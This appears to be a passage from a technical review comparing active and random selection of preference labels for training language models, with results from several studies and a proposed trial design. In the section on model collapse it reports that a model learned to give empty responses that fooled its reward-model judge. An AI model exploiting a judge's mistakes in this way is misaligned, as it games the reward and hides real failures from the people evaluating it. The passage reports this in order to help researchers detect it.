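Suppose the learner collects 100 judge labels on pairs that differ by one point of accuracy and one unit of length, each with a noise weight of 0.2. If the more accurate response is always longer, $A$, $C$ and $D$ are all 20, and no information about the preference for accuracy remains because the learner can't distinguish it from a bias towards length. If the more accurate response is longer in 75 pairs and shorter in 25, $C$ falls to 10 and 15 of the 20 units remain. With an even split, $C$ is 0 and all 20 units remain.

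Du and colleagues' design, NAOD, uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to choose comparisons that make this adjusted information as useful as possible for the final policy. They tested it on recorded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using 17 model judges and 15 budgets. The budgets combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They repeated each test on 15 random splits of the data. The regret in the table is how much worse the learned policy is than one based on a reward fitted to separate human labels.

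| How the comparisons were chosen | Mean regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Least predictable label | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same design as NAOD, without the adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjustment lowered mean regret by 29.1%, and NAOD had lower regret in 14 of the 15 splits. NAOD's regret was also 18.9% lower than that of ordinary D-optimal design, the stronger competitor. Accuracy hardly changed, so the test gives little reason to expect much better predictions of what people will choose.

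The budgets also exclude 8,575 earlier comparisons, labeled by both humans and judges, that the learner used to learn how each judge tends to err. A developer without such a collection might do better without the adjustment. In a simulation where the learner bought 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted design when it had few earlier examples, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920.

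## Does active selection beat random sampling when language models are trained?

Several research groups have trained one language model on actively selected comparisons and another on random ones. Between 2023 and 2025, they mostly reported that active selection worked better. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, then tried one of the best-known selection rules on newer models, and it did not beat random selection. These trials average win rates and rewards over prompts, so they are weak evidence about the worst mistake, which Das and colleagues' theorem concerns.

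### Film reviews and a hand-picked pool of dialogues

Das and colleagues tested the practical version of APO, which labels the most uncertain pairs in batches. Their first task was to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They generated 10,000 pairs of continuations, used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one in each pair, and set aside 2,000 pairs for testing.

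A reward model trained on the 5% of the data that APO chose predicted the test labels much better than one trained on a random 40%. If these percentages refer to the 8,000 training pairs, that is 400 labels against 3,200. Das and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with 10% of the data for APO and 40% for random selection. APO's model beat the starting model 72% of the time, compared with 54% for random selection. The figure was 62% for AE-DPO, a variant of Mehta and colleagues' algorithm, and 56% for APL, which labels the pairs on which the model being trained is most confident.

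An eightfold saving in labels is large, but the task was unusually easy for the learner. The labels depended only on which continuation was more positive, so they were reliable even for nearly tied pairs. Human labels on such pairs would often be close to random. The classifier that supplied the labels also scored the trained models.

The second task used single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset and Gemma-2b, a model with two billion parameters. Das and colleagues used a separate reward model to sort the pairs by the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. They then built a training pool of 4,500 pairs with a difference between −1 and 1, 2,500 between 1 and 3, and 1,000 above 3. They acknowledge that random selection is more likely to do badly on this pool because over half of it consists of close pairs.

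APO's reward model was more accurate than random selection's at every budget shown, up to 4,000 labels, with either 5 or 20 passes over the training data. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with APO won 55% of its comparisons with the starting model, while the one trained with random selection won 40%. Unless there were many ties, training on random pairs made the model worse. The result shows that APO can work on a pool where random selection fails, but not how often developers have such pools.

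### Choosing prompts by the value of their best response

Mehta and colleagues adapted AE-Borda to language models. Their version draws a large batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the current model. It estimates uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts of one layer switched off (dropout) and measuring how much the response probabilities vary. It then selects the prompts where the value of the best response is most uncertain for labeling. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the trained models, comparing each pair of responses in both orders.

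They ran eight trials, combining GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with four datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, Reddit posts, requests for haiku and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Their method outperformed uniform selection later in training, by over 13% at best. But they describe the results as noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few repetitions.

Neither method improved the win rate on the quiz questions much. This is unsurprising, since labels on some trivia questions don't teach a model the answers to others. The researchers had defined a blank as better than a wrong answer, and they also measured how often the model left a question blank when it would have got it wrong. The model trained with their method did this more often than the one trained with uniform selection, though both rarely left a blank.

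In a further test, they trained Llama-7B on pairs from existing datasets, which they selected using the uncertainty of rewards instead of win probabilities. This rule beat both random selection and choosing the prompts whose responses had the most variable probabilities. The second comparison suggests that it matters what the learner is uncertain about, although these results were noisy too.

### Labelling the pairs on which the model is confident

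Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed APL, the rule that Oh and colleagues later tested. Like ADPO, it uses the language model as its own reward model. The reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

up to a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, and $\beta$ controls how closely the first must stay to the second. The difference between the rewards of two responses is the *implicit margin*.

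In each round, APL samples 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, generates two responses to each with the current model, and labels the 128 pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. A second version first keeps only the prompts with high *entropy*, those for which the model spreads its probability over many different responses. After each round, Muldrew and colleagues retrained the model from the beginning on all the labels so far.

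GPT-4 was the labeller and judge, and the models had about 0.8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates averaged over nine runs. For film reviews, the win rate is against the starting model, and for Reddit posts it is against human-written summaries.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
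| | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors were mostly around one point or less, so several of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On film reviews, 256 labels chosen by margin did nearly as well as 512 random ones, and 512 chosen by margin did nearly as well as 768 random ones. The reduction in labels needed shrank from about half to about a third as the budget grew. Choosing by entropy alone had no consistent benefit.

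The first batch made no clear difference because the model had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences. Later, the rule selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. Muldrew and colleagues argue that the rule works because DPO makes larger updates for pairs that the model gets wrong.

But DPO also makes smaller updates for pairs that the model gets right. Suppose a pair has an implicit margin of 2. DPO multiplies its update by $\sigma(2)=0.88$ if the label contradicts the margin and by $\sigma(-2)=0.12$ if the label agrees. For a pair with a margin of 0, the multiplier is always 0.5. The average multiplier for pairs with a margin of 2 is therefore above 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half of them. It is 0.42 if the model is wrong on 40% of them, and 0.20 if it is wrong on 10%.

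So APL's early advantage probably also depends on something else, such as greater differences between the selected responses. As the model improves, the rule uses more and more labels on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### Choosing for coverage inside the network

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply optimal design to DPO. They approximate the DPO objective as linear in the network's last layer, then compute a D-optimal design to collect new labels or pick the most informative part of an existing dataset. They prove that the errors in the fitted margins shrink as labels accumulate, and report good results in simulations that match the theory and with language models.

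The D-optimal criterion is closely related to APO's uncertainty. Adding a comparison $z$ to the unweighted information matrix changes its determinant by a factor of

$$\frac{\det(V+zz^\top)}{\det V}=1+z^\top V^{-1}z.$$

A learner that adds one comparison at a time to maximize the determinant therefore always picks the most uncertain comparison, as APO does. The two rules differ only when the matrix includes weights for label noise. Zhao and Jun compared both rules with random selection, but they used a frozen network, so their test doesn't show what happens when training changes the features.

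*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with the whole model. For each response, it computes the gradient of the implicit reward, which lists how much the reward would change if each parameter changed slightly. It uses the difference between two responses' gradients as the feature difference $z$. A full gradient has one number for every model parameter, so the method computes gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. It selects the pair with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$ and updates $V$ before selecting the next.

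The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to write summaries and long answers to questions. Each round produced three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, of which 50 were labelled. A reward model fitted to human preferences supplied the labels and scored the trained model's responses to 100 prompts. Across these models and datasets, ActiveDPO led to higher average rewards than random selection, APO and APL.

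APL did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues give an explanation similar to the calculation above. APL helps at first, when the model often ranks pairs with a large margin incorrectly, but later it selects pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly. APO's results varied across settings. However, Lin and colleagues kept APO's original procedure, which doesn't generate new responses as the model improves, so APO chose from an older pool than ActiveDPO did.

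They also checked whether different models need different data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate parts of a dataset, then trained both resulting models on each of three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for one model and the worst for the other. This is a problem for any rule that chooses comparisons independently of the model being trained.

### A trial in which random selection held up

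Oh and colleagues tested APL in online DPO, in which the current model generates new responses throughout training. They used Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The three tasks were avoiding harmful answers, giving helpful ones, and following general instructions, each with 10,000 examples. Before the comparison, they fine-tuned every model for one pass on the preferred responses in the dataset.

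They then either chose pairs at random or applied APL's rule, keeping the prompts with the highest entropy and, among those, the pairs with the largest implicit margins. Both methods used the same number of labels and training steps. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers repeated each run three times and measured the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model, as well as the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

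With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons:

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Avoiding harm | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Avoiding harm | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
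| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and APL in the other 10. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini, the gap is 18.7 points and the standard deviations are about one point. With the largest model and GPT-5 as the judge, APL's win rate was 49%, so training produced no improvement over the starting model. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL has little or no benefit over random selection, but on these figures it often did harm when the judge was good.

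Four of APL's ten wins were by two points or less. In five of the other six, random selection's standard deviation was between 20 and 39 points, which suggests that some of its runs performed very poorly.

### When the model collapses

In many of these runs, the model collapsed. When Gemma-2B learned to avoid harm with the reward model Beaver as the judge, its responses to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps. After 500 steps they were all empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response can't cause harm, and the reward model scored it higher than a real one. In another run, with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

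These failures showed up in the benchmarks but not in the win rate. On the harm task with Beaver, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. One run losing nearly 30 points and two losing nothing would give about the same numbers. With APL, accuracy hardly changed. The pattern was similar with the DeBERTa judge. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

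Their results for general instructions make this less convincing. When Skywork, a stronger reward model, was the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each lost over 9 points on average with either method. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under APL but gained 1.1 under random selection. Of the 27 combinations, six had average losses above 9 points under random selection and three did under APL. With three runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

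None of these collapses happened with a GPT-5 judge, so a better judge looks like a more reliable way to prevent collapse than APL.

APL also took much longer than random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of selecting, labelling and updating compared with 9. Over the trial's 625 training steps, that adds about 30 hours, or about $120 if a graphics processor costs four dollars an hour. This is more than 10,000 labels would cost from an AI judge at less than a cent each, but only about 1% of the cost of 10,000 human labels at a dollar each. The extra time is a strong objection to APL when the judge is cheap and a weak one when people do the labelling. Human labels would, however, also make the lower win rates more expensive.

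### Why random selection was hard to beat

APL's rule differs from the remedy the theory suggests. In Das and colleagues' hard problem, a learner that has seen only good contexts fits a margin on them twice as large as its margin on $b$. A rule that always labels the comparison with the largest margin would keep choosing good contexts and never reach $b$, whereas random selection would eventually draw $b$ and APO would choose it second. Oh and colleagues did not test a rule based on coverage, and they list testing only one rule among their limitations.

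They offer two explanations for their result. The first is that a modern model has already learned so much from its original training that it needs only a little steering, which random comparisons can provide. The trials fit this fairly well. Muldrew and colleagues saw gains with models of 0.8 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. In CoAct's experiments, too, all the methods performed similarly when the starting model was strong. But none of these trials used a model with more than eight billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues leave open what happens with models of 70 billion or more.

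Their second explanation is that fresh responses from the current model are already so varied and relevant that the model learns well from a random sample of them. This can't be sufficient by itself, because both Muldrew et al. and Lin et al. also generated new responses in every round and still found that active selection beat random sampling.

The opposite explanation is also possible. If one model writes both responses, even the most different pair may not differ much in quality, so a rule that selects pairs with wide gaps has few to choose from. Selecting for wide gaps worked much better for Melikidze and colleagues, who drew their responses from 30 models of very different sizes. Oh and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart by measuring how much the judge's scores vary among the responses to each prompt.

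The number of labels probably matters as well, because active selection helps most when random sampling would leave gaps, and a large random sample leaves few. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, when their method's advantage was already shrinking. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps with batches of 64 pairs, which takes 10,000 labels even if the model used every labelled pair four times. Suppose only one pair in a hundred measures some useful feature. A random sample of 10,000 includes about 100 such pairs, but a first round of 50 labels, as in Lin and colleagues' trial, has a 61% chance of including none.

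### Poor estimates and large batches

A selection rule can also be worse than random if it measures the wrong thing. APL's entropy and implicit margin both add up contributions from every word of a response, so they can be large just because the response is long. Lin and colleagues found the opposite bias in their rule, which favoured short responses because gradients tend to be smaller for long texts, until they rescaled all the gradients to the same magnitude. This correction consistently improved results on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries, which vary less in length.

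Selecting a batch by uncertainty can also fill it with near-duplicates. Suppose 500 pairs in a pool have almost the same feature difference, of length 1, and the pairs that measure other features have differences of length 0.9. Before any labels are collected, with 1 on the diagonal of $V$, the uncertainty about each pair equals the length of its feature difference. A rule that takes the 50 most uncertain pairs would therefore choose all of them from the 500 near-duplicates. A random batch would include other features in proportion to their share of the pool.

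The practical version of APO has this weakness because it updates $V$ only after each batch. ActiveDPO avoids it by updating $V$ after each selection. In the example, the first selection reduces the uncertainty about the near-copies from 1 to 0.71, so the next pair comes from a different direction. Updating $V$ needs no label, so it doesn't slow down the labellers. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also identifies redundant choices as a weakness of simple uncertainty rules. Its method adds a second score that favours prompts that add variety to those already chosen.

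Random selection has neither problem. It doesn't depend on any estimate of uncertainty, and a random batch is as varied as the pool it comes from. A coverage rule is only useful if it improves on that variety, and a rule that ignores variety can easily reduce it.

### What an average win rate would miss

Suppose the failure in the theorem affected a type of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the pool, and an active rule corrected it. Lin and colleagues scored their models on 100 prompts, and a random set of that size has a 90% chance of including no such prompt. For the 1,024 test prompts that Muldrew and colleagues used, the chance is 36%. Even with a very large test set, winning every comparison on those prompts instead of losing every one would raise the overall win rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard errors of 0.3 to 1.7 points in Muldrew and colleagues' trial.

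A rule that prevented the worst mistake could therefore score the same as random selection in all of these trials, or even slightly worse, because labels used on rare prompts are not available for common ones. Oh and colleagues' result is good evidence against using APL to raise an average score, but it is not evidence that random selection covers rare prompts. The favourable trials don't show that active selection covers them, either.

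Mehta and colleagues measured the largest loss across contexts only in their simulations, where each context and each action was a single number. For the language models, they reported overall win rates and how often the models left quiz questions blank.

### A fairer comparison

A trial should give every method the same prompts, the same starting model and equally fresh responses, and count all the labels each method uses, including any for its first estimates. A rule that picks pairs that produce large updates may need a lower learning rate, so researchers should put equal effort into tuning each method's training settings instead of reusing settings that suit one of them.

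The judge that supplies the labels should not be the only one that scores the result. Otherwise, a method can appear to succeed when the model has only learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened with the empty responses. Benchmarks of general ability help to detect this. Human judgements of a sample would be better, because a second AI judge may share some of the first one's mistakes.

More repetitions are necessary too. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, as several did in Oh and colleagues' experiments, a two-point gap between methods equals two standard errors only with about 18 runs of each. With three runs of each, the gap has to be about five points. Researchers can save compute by using small models for most of the repetitions, although the results may not carry over to larger ones.

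In Oh and colleagues' trial, APL actively selected both the prompts and the pairs, so the trial can't show which choice caused the lower win rates. A clearer design would compare four learners: one that chooses both at random, one that actively selects only prompts, one that actively selects only pairs, and one that actively selects both. At least one of the selection rules should aim for coverage, which theoretical results favor.

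To test the theorem's prediction, the researchers would also have to score rare prompts separately. They could build a pool of 10,000 prompts that includes 20 messages from bereaved users, and set aside another 400 such messages for testing, which would keep the standard error of a win rate to at most 2.5 percentage points. They could then train models on 100, 500 and 2,000 labels. Random samples of those sizes would include, on average, 0.2, 1 and 4 of the bereavement messages.

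If the theorem describes real models well, random selection should do badly on these messages at the smallest budget, even if it does well on average, and a coverage rule should do better. If random selection does equally well, the model must have learned from other prompts how to answer these messages. The common prompts would then already measure the features that matter, and the pool wouldn't have the gap that the theorem requires.
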